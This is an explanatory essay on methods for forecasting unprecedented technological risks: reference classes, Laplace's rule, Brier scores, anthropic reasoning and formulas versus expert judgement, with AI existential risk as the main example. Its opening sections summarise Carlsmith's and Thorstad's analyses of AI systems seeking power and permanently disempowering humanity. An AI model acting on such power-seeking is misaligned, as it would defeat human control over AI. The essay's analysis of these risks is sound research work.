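# Simple arguments and elaborate models in forecasting unprecedented technological risks

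## What counts as simple, elaborate and unprecedented

Forecasts of unprecedented technological risk estimate how likely a technology is to cause a kind of harm that has not yet occurred. Forecasters therefore cannot base the probability on how often such harm has happened. Some use a simple argument, which rests on a few premises, a few adjustable numbers or one past regularity. Others build an elaborate model from many linked causal steps or parameters and estimate each one separately. Nuclear engineers have built such models since the 1970s. Much of the present dispute about these forecasts concerns artificial intelligence.

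*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives both a simple and an elaborate answer to whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The simple answer is that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for changing the world, so building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. People often support this with an analogy to chimpanzees, whose fate now lies in human hands because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but imperfect. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no hand in designing humans, whereas humans will shape the agents they build. The simple argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe.

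Carlsmith's long answer has six premises about the years up to 2070. The first is that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it. The second is that there are strong incentives to build and deploy them. The third is that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5% overall. A year later he had raised his estimate to above 10%.

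Six steps is few by engineering standards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the engineering tradition to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large application of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the component failures and human errors that could combine to produce it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forwards according to whether each safety system works. Analysts also use Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each event depends on the others, so they can use new data about one event to update the probabilities of the rest. Researchers are now applying these methods to AI, where quantitative modelling is "still in its infancy", according to *A Methodology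 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

The choice of method matters because the answers lie so far apart. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, set eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics to work on the question for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. At the end the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The median sceptic put it at 0.12%, lower by a factor of about 170. (The institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, a narrower event than Carlsmith's.)

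Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Differences in method explain some of it. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast. But both groups also started from a simple observation. For the sceptics, it was that the world usually changes slowly. For the worried group, it was that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. It would therefore be wrong to call one side "simple" and the other "elaborate", and the terms themselves are part of the problem.

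### Four senses of "simple"

Statisticians usually judge a model's simplicity by its number of parameters, the numbers a forecaster must set before the model gives an answer. The forecast that tomorrow's share price will equal today's has none. A straight trend line has two, a starting level and a slope, and a neural network may have millions. A model can have many inputs but few parameters. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes an index for US presidential elections that uses all 27 variables from nine earlier models and weights them equally, so nobody has to estimate 27 separate weights. The index's errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical earlier model. Green and Armstrong count it as simple because their own test is whether the people who use a forecast can understand how it works.

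A different contrast is between actuarial prediction, which applies a fixed rule to recorded data, and clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in their head. A trained neural network is a fixed rule because it gives the same forecast whenever it is given the same data, even though no human can follow its steps. An expert's verdict may take one line to state but rest on dozens of impressions that the expert could not list.

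Forecasts also differ in whether they draw on past frequencies or causal reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, illustrate the two with car insurance and Sherlock Holmes. An insurer counts accidents among similar drivers and needs no theory of why any of them crashed. Holmes, before a stakeout, puts the chance of catching his man at exactly two-thirds. He has no record of similar stakeouts, so he derives the number from his deduction that the suspect is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Causal reasoning can be as short as this or can fill a fault tree with hundreds of branches.

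Finally, an argument can have few or many premises, as Carlsmith's two answers do. This measure of simplicity is the easiest to apply but the least reliable, because anyone can turn six premises into one by joining them with "and". A single premise can also assert a great deal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the argument that AI agents will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. He finds that it depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different goals would nearly all find power useful for reaching them. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of the thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, do not establish this strong version. Even readers who reject his verdict can accept that a short argument may leave as much to defend as a long one.

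Trend lines have the same weakness. Suppose that accidents at a certain type of chemical plant have fallen by 5% a year for a decade. Extending the line for another decade takes only two numbers. But the fall had causes, perhaps newer equipment, stricter inspection, better training and the closure of the worst plants. Anyone who extends the line assumes that each cause will persist at about the same strength, or that something equally strong will replace any that fades. The closures, however, must stop when no bad plants remain. A model that spelled out the causes would show this limit, but the modeller could be wrong about any of the four, whereas the trend line at least records their combined effect.

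Six of these forecasts, sorted by all four senses, come out as follows.

| Forecast | Numbers to estimate | How the evidence is weighed | What it draws on | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's share price equals today's | None | Fixed rule | Past pattern | One |
| Straight trend line | Two | Fixed rule | Past pattern | One stated, many unstated |
| Election index of 27 variables | Few, as all weights are equal | Fixed rule | Past pattern and causal knowledge | One for each variable |
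| Neural network | Up to millions | Fixed rule | Past pattern | One: new cases resemble old ones |
| Carlsmith's two claims | None | Judgement | Causal reasoning | Two |
| Carlsmith's chain | Six | Judgement | Causal reasoning | Six |

No row is simple in every column without qualification except the share price, and there the forecast is that nothing happens.

### Base rates, baselines and scores

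A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among past cases that someone judges similar, and those cases form the reference class. A car insurer's reference class might be all drivers in one city, or only those who match the customer's age and type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of past data might shift a car-accident estimate by 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters far more for less familiar events. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several reference classes for how far artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) would come to control the resources that humans now control, and his starting values ranged from 5% to 60%.

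A baseline is a deliberately plain forecast, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that other forecasts must beat to be worth using. Many fail to beat it. Green and Armstrong report a forecasting competition, published in 2011, in which the typical neural network was 4% less accurate than a forecast of no change. They explain that "no change" can be hard to beat either because the situation really is stable or because forecasters know too little to improve on the assumption that it is. In the second case, a good score for "no change" reflects the forecasters' ignorance and is not evidence that things will stay as they are.

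An out-of-sample test scores a forecast on outcomes that played no part in building it. Without one, a modeller can mistake a good fit to past data for an ability to predict. Green and Armstrong cite a 1983 experiment in which two economists, Peach and Webb, built models from randomly chosen economic variables. The models fitted past data about as well as established models in the economics journals. This failure is called overfitting. A model with enough adjustable numbers will fit chance patterns in its data, which makes its new forecasts worse.

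The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed for weather forecasts of rain. In its common modern form, the score for a single forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

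Brier's example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone with no skill beyond knowing that base rate would say 30% every time. Each of the three wet occasions would then cost (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and each of the seven dry ones 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 2.10 and the average 0.21. The real forecaster, who varied the probability from one occasion to the next, scored about 0.095, less than half as much. (Brier's own figures are twice these, 0.42 and 0.19, because he added the squared gap for "no rain" to the gap for "rain".)

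Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is p but announces q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The slope of that expression with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest, and so best, when q equals p. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 30% and 0.30 if they round down to 0%.

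All of this requires repeated outcomes, but the question of an AI catastrophe by 2100 will have only one, and nobody will be left to score it if humanity goes extinct. If the century passes safely, the forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and the forecast of 0.12% scores almost exactly zero. But if 20% were the right probability, a safe century would still happen four times out of five.

### Degrees of novelty

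"Unprecedented" also covers a range. The mildest case is a new instance of a familiar kind, such as the next driver, the next election or tomorrow's rain. A more serious case is a familiar quantity moving outside its past range. Asteroid impacts are the easiest example to forecast, because astronomers can extrapolate from records of thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones that nobody has observed, and physics supports the extrapolation. Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, are harder to forecast because no physical law fixes how fast they rise. The most extreme case is a kind of event that nobody has seen, such as humanity losing control of AI systems more capable than itself.

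There is no sharp line between unprecedented events and others. Greece's possible exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 because no country had left before. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, pointed out that it would also be a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion, all of which have precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor, who quote him, accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but consider human extinction caused by AI much closer to unique than any such political event.

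The less precedent an event has, the more of our uncertainty about it is ignorance. Lohn (2026) illustrates this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on the hidden faces. For familiar events such as cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics, most of the faces are visible. Most are hidden for existential risk from AI, because it has no history of repeated events.

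A single forecast can include premises that range from familiar to unprecedented. In Carlsmith's chain, the premise that companies will have strong incentives to deploy useful systems is a new case of something familiar. The premise that AI systems will reach a certain level of ability extends a known trend beyond its observed range. The premise that their power-seeking would permanently disempower humanity has no precedent of any kind. Evidence about forecasting accuracy may therefore apply to some of these premises and not others. The same difficulty limits the engineers' methods. Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment works where analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail, and that general-purpose AI in open-ended settings does not meet this condition.

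The great majority of studies of forecasting accuracy deal with events that have close precedents. Green and Armstrong's review covers 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers, on subjects such as product sales, television audiences, air traffic, economic series, students' grades and elections. Even their discussion of "unusual events" uses examples such as the take-up of two new government programmes.

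The middle of the range has less coverage. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, and its later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, could score only the 38 questions that had resolved by then, all of them short-term. On some of these, which concerned AI benchmarks, models scored higher than the forecasters had expected, and superforecasters were further off than the specialists. The tournament also produced probabilities for unprecedented events, but no outcomes to check them against. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who organised the tournament, acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

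## Setting a starting probability for something that has never happened

A forecaster can set a starting probability for a harm that has never happened by looking at cases that resemble it in some way. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the outside view. The inside view builds a forecast from the details of the case itself, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far.

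Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, traces the distinction to a school textbook he worked on in the 1970s. After about a year, when his team had written a couple of chapters, he asked each member how long the rest would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The book took eight more years to finish.

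Kahneman regards the close match as a fluke. He favors the outside view because a plan can go wrong in many ways. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials all delayed the book. Each was too unlikely for anyone to plan for, but some delay of this kind was likely, and the records of other teams already included such delays. He recommends starting from the base rate and adjusting it for what the forecaster knows about the particular case. People seldom do this unprompted. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

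### Base rates in project forecasts

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting and applied it to the costs of large transport projects. Planners of a new subway, for example, first collect data on comparable completed projects. They calculate how far each project's final cost differed from its estimate, then use the spread of these errors to correct their own estimate. The correction moves their best guess towards the average of the class and widens the range around it. For a typical rail project, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners need to add 40% to a conventional estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget.

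Britain made the method compulsory for major public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 British transport projects approved after that date with a government review of 50 earlier public projects. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Park also examined 68 American transport projects whose planners used computer simulation instead. British planners set budgets they expect to meet half the time, and 62% of their projects met them. American planners set budgets they expect to meet 70% of the time, but only 53% of their projects did.

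These results are good evidence that base rates can correct forecasts that err in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence about any single project. The British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the method corrected the average error without showing which projects would go wrong. Park's data also exclude cancelled projects, which include many of the worst.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers on the method and found mostly favourable results, with exceptions. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no urgent need for the method because existing forecasts were fairly accurate. A study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank found that the method screened out some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones.

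### The reference class problem

Nearly all of this evidence comes from kinds of projects that have been completed many times. Flyvbjerg considers the outside view most useful for non-routine projects, by which he means ones that are new to a particular place or organisation. A city building its first subway can consult other cities' records, but no such records exist for a technology that is new to the whole world.

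No one has yet built a fusion power plant, for example, so cost analysts have proposed using other projects of similar novelty and complexity, as Cantarelli and colleagues report. Analysts then have to decide which projects are similar enough. Including a broad range of projects provides plenty of data, but the cases differ widely, while including only close matches may leave too few for reliable statistics.

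The reference class problem is that any event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the data do not show which class is right. Advanced AI is a new kind of software, a general-purpose technology like electricity, a possible weapon and perhaps something like a more intelligent species. Nothing in the first two classes has ended civilisation, but the last suggests that humans, as the less intelligent species, have reason to worry. Freitas-Groff's starting values vary widely, which shows how much can depend on the choice of class.

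The phrase "outside view" can hide that choice. *Inside vs. outside view*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the two terms, notes that people now use them in several related senses, and that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to avoid both terms. Many people, for instance, also count extending a trend line as an outside view, and forecasting tournaments have used trend lines as baselines. A forecaster who appeals to the outside view should therefore name the reference class and say why the new case belongs in it.

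### Laplace's rule of succession

If a harm has never occurred in the forecaster's chosen class, its observed frequency is zero, but that does not make it impossible. Three safe flights, for example, do not prove that a new aircraft cannot crash. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed this problem by asking what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

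Laplace's rule of succession treats each past case as a trial with the same unknown probability p of the event. Before any trials, every value of p between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. A value of p would produce n trials without the event with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the clean record shifts belief towards low values. The average of p, weighted in this way, is

1/(n + 2).

An easy way to remember the result is to add two imaginary trials to the record, one where the event happened and one where it did not.

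No technology has yet ended civilisation. If we count 20 transformative technologies, such as farming, printing and steam power, as the trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/22 chance (4.5%) of doing so. If we count 10,000 inventions of every kind, the chance is 1/10,002 (about 0.01%). The two estimates use the same historical record but differ by a factor of about 450.

Much of the gap comes from what counts as "the next one". Under the same rule, after n safe trials, the chance of at least one disaster in the next k is k/(n + k + 1). For five more transformative technologies after the first 20, this gives 5/26, or 19%. For 2,500 more inventions after the first 10,000, it gives 20%. The two lists therefore give nearly the same risk when each is extended by a quarter. They differ in whether AI counts as one trial among 20 or one among 10,000, and the formula cannot settle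 that. Anyone who quotes 4.5% or 0.01% for AI has already assumed how much of the danger from technology to assign to AI alone.

The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk, so it treats the wheel and the hydrogen bomb as equally likely to end civilisation. Before any trials, n is zero and the rule gives a probability of 1/2, which implies that the first technology on either list had an even chance of ending civilisation. Few people would accept that estimate for farming. The high starting value also raises every later estimate, especially when the list is short.

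### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) tried to improve this starting point. Davidson wanted to estimate when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence that costs no more than human labour. He asked what someone should believe about this if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and had since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had succeeded. The work is now a historical example because it deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, but it shows clearly how such a calculation depends on its inputs.

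Davidson first applied Laplace's rule by treating each year as a trial. There had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/81, or 20%. But the same rule implied that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Changing the trial from one year to one month raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the research had changed.

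Davidson therefore replaced the 1/2 with a first-trial probability that the forecaster chooses. If this is 1/N, and the other settings stay as in Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of success by 2036 is then 16/(N + 79). A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 12%, 1/300 gives 4.2% and 1/3,000 gives 0.5%. Decades of failure matter much less than under Laplace's rule. Starting from 1/300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from 64 years without success.

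Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability. The first was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, for which his estimates ran from 1/300 to 1/50, with a lower limit of 1/3,000. The second was the transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, we should expect an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade, which suggested an upper limit of about 1/100. The third was past developments that transformed work and society, which suggested a limit of 1/130, based on only two cases. The fourth was notable open conjectures in mathematics, which had been solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. This class had the best data, but Davidson thought it the least relevant to building AI. He settled on 1/300, with a preferred range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all the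 arguments behind it fairly weak.

He then changed the definition of a trial. In one version, a trial was a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers had done so far. In another, it was a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Because both quantities were growing fast, these definitions resulted in more trials before 2036 and therefore a higher probability.

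| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure for computing power is high partly because Davidson also gave weight to a starting date later than 1956. His final estimate was 8%, an average of several versions that he weighted by intuition. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

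A reader's comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, objected that research has no clear "first trial" and that it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this. He argued that a forecaster can drop the trials, state a probability for each total amount of effort that success might require, and get the same answers. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades their yearly chance of success came within a factor of two of his own model's. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the forecast still depends entirely on its inputs, so anyone who doubts the 1/300 has no reason to accept the 8%.

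### Whether such numbers should guide policy

AI timelines have research records to support them, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no comparable support. They start from the principle that a state must justify restricting what people may do, for example by limiting the release of AI models. An expert's estimate that the risk is 10% can serve as a justification, in their view, only if the expert can explain the 10%.

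Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past frequencies cannot justify a starting probability, because every proposed reference class misses the main uncertainties. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no tested theory from which to derive the probability, as there is for asteroids. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and point out that the estimates have no bearing on loss of control.

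A good record on everyday questions is weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of tiny risks aren't too high. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet if the two predicted separate sets of events with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell them apart reliably by their Brier scores. If both predicted the same events, it would take tens of thousands, which is still far too many to be practical.

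Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they support forecasts of AI milestones such as benchmark results. Their objection is to basing costly policies on extinction estimates. (Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes a broader case for treating AI like earlier technologies.)

The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $1 trillion and halve the chance of a catastrophe whose damage the government puts at $1,000 trillion. The restriction's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the original chance is above 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the restriction is acting as though the chance were lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups gave estimates of 0.12% and 20%, which fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so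 their disagreement matters to the decision even if neither number is precise.

The first reader to comment on the essay made a related point. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident of either claim. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, and they recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are attractive where they exist, but a government still has to decide whether they are enough, and that depends on how large it thinks the risk is.

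The reply is right that a government cannot avoid the judgement by refusing to write down a number. But this doesn't make any particular number more reliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about that. The government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the level at which its decision would change, and a rough estimate is sometimes enough to tell.

### Records that only survivors can read

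A record with no catastrophe can also mislead because nobody can observe a history in which everyone died. Survivors will find a record free of extinctions however dangerous the past was. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, since observers exist only in places that have escaped them. They used the ages of planets instead. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

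Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how much humanity's survival could distort risk estimates based on the historical record. In their example, a giant volcanic eruption had a 50% chance of occurring in some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories have no eruption, and another 5% have an eruption with survivors. Survivors would therefore find an eruption in their past in only 5 out of 55 cases, or 9%. If they took that as the true probability, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. If an eruption would always kill everyone, survivors would never find one in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record then deserves no confidence.

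Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that having survived is itself evidence that fatal events are rare. Suppose a fatal eruption has either a 50% or a 1% chance of happening each century, and ten centuries have passed safely. The chance of surviving that long is about 0.1% in the dangerous world and 90% in the safe one. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely should now favour the safe world by more than 900 to 1. Although survivors could not have seen a fatal eruption, they were also much less likely to exist if such eruptions were common.

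Thomas compares this with a study of diet. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence about their diet, because the researcher would have found such people whatever they ate. But if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for their diet. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is informative too. For disasters that are only sometimes fatal, he accepts that the survivors' record alone understates the danger. But survival is itself evidence of a lower danger, and the two effects cancel, so the observed rate is about right.

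*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a separate essay, reaches the same conclusion but describes the argument as extremely uncertain. Philosophers have not settled whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in the way they treat a run of coin tosses. Thomas has the stronger argument in the cases above, because the opposing view requires survivors to ignore something they know.

Even someone who agrees with Ćirković and colleagues can learn from the absence of disasters that would have left witnesses. No technology has killed half of humanity, and if one had, the survivors would have recorded it. The absence of very large accidents is reassuring when extinction would be the extreme end of a range of accidents, but less so when a danger would cause no smaller disasters first.

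Suppose the record of 20 transformative technologies without a civilisation-ending catastrophe counts in full as evidence. If each technology had carried a 20% chance of ending civilisation, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving them all. At 1% each, the chance of survival would have been 82%, and at 0.01% each, 99.8%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 20% per technology, but only weak evidence for 0.01% over 1%. It also applies to AI only if AI is the same kind of case as the other 20, and those who fear AI most think it is not.

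## Weighing evidence by fixed rule or by expert judgement

A forecaster usually has to combine a starting probability with other facts about the case. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts do this better in their heads or by applying a fixed formula. He considered questions such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a patient will recover, with the expert and the formula working from the same facts. Researchers have since made well over a hundred such comparisons. Almost all concern people rather than technologies, but they are still good evidence on how far to trust an expert's overall impression.

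### What the comparisons found

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparisons back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from three Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

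Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and Recht gives figures for two of them. When they predicted that a man would keep his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's count. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the count. Grove and Meehl mention three psychiatrists and put them slightly ahead of the count in predicting successes but far behind in predicting failures. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

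By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 comparisons, and after a later correction to one of them, the experts had not beaten the fixed rule in any. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. They had the formula's two inputs, an aptitude score and a high-school record, plus further tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men. In a 1941 study, a 30-item scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Across 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the hospital's psychiatrists about 45%. Many of the 30 items were themselves psychiatric impressions, so the psychiatrists supplied useful evidence but combined it less accurately than the scale did.

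Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In an earlier count of the same studies, Grove and Meehl found the formula clearly more accurate in 64, the experts in 8, and the two nearly equal in 64. They called a difference clear if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Recht also summarises a 2006 review of 48 comparisons by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which the formula was more accurate in 52%, the experts in 10%, and the two were about even in 38%.

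A tie was therefore about as common as a win for the formula, and an average gain of 10% is modest. But the experts had more information than the formula in most of the 136 studies, and never had less. Experience and professional training made almost no difference to the result. The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, so they do not identify a field where experts are more accurate. When accuracy is equal, the formula is still preferable because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

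In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared predictions by formulas and by experts across 25 samples of workers and students. They measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For job performance the correlation was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts. For promotion it was 0.42 against 0.36, and for students' grades 0.58 against 0.48. Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes studied. Even the better method left most of the variation in outcomes unexplained. For job performance, formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation and experts for about 8%.

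The more accurate method is also not always the better one. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mainly to different thresholds for diagnosing a disease. A doctor who diagnoses it more readily misses fewer sick patients but raises more false alarms. The better method then depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The same is true of warnings about catastrophes, where a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

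### Why crude formulas work

Most of the formulas in these studies multiply each predictor by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined what he called "improper" models, whose weights are chosen in some other way. They might be all equal, random or copied from an expert's habits. The table gives his results as correlations with the true outcome.

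| What people predicted | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
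| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

The random weights were random only in size. Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets for each task, but always made each predictor count in the right direction, so that a better test score never lowered a student's predicted grade. Dawes had already reported on random weights in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). Equal weights did better still, beating the human judges in all five tasks and the fitted weights in three of the four where Dawes could compare them.

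Psychiatric diagnosis was the exception, with 861 patients for 11 predictors, or about 78 per predictor, whereas the grades data had only nine students per predictor. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they outperform equal weights on new cases. With fewer cases, they overfit. Fitted weights need far more data in financial markets. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) cites a calculation that an investor choosing among 50 assets would need about five centuries of data before optimised weights reliably beat equal shares.

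Equal weights are a good choice when data are scarce, but Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights did better across their 136 studies. The unweighted sums in that comparison often used raw scores, which Dawes warns against because a predictor measured in hundreds will outweigh one measured in single digits unless the forecaster first puts them on a common scale.

Suppose a safety agency wants to rank chemical plants by the likely cost of accidents, using three predictors: past leaks, the age of the equipment and the share of untrained staff. It expresses each in standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread) above or below the average plant. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated with one another and their true correlations with accident costs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Those correlations are then also the best weights. Three plants would score as follows.

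| Plant | Leaks | Age | Untrained staff | Score with best weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

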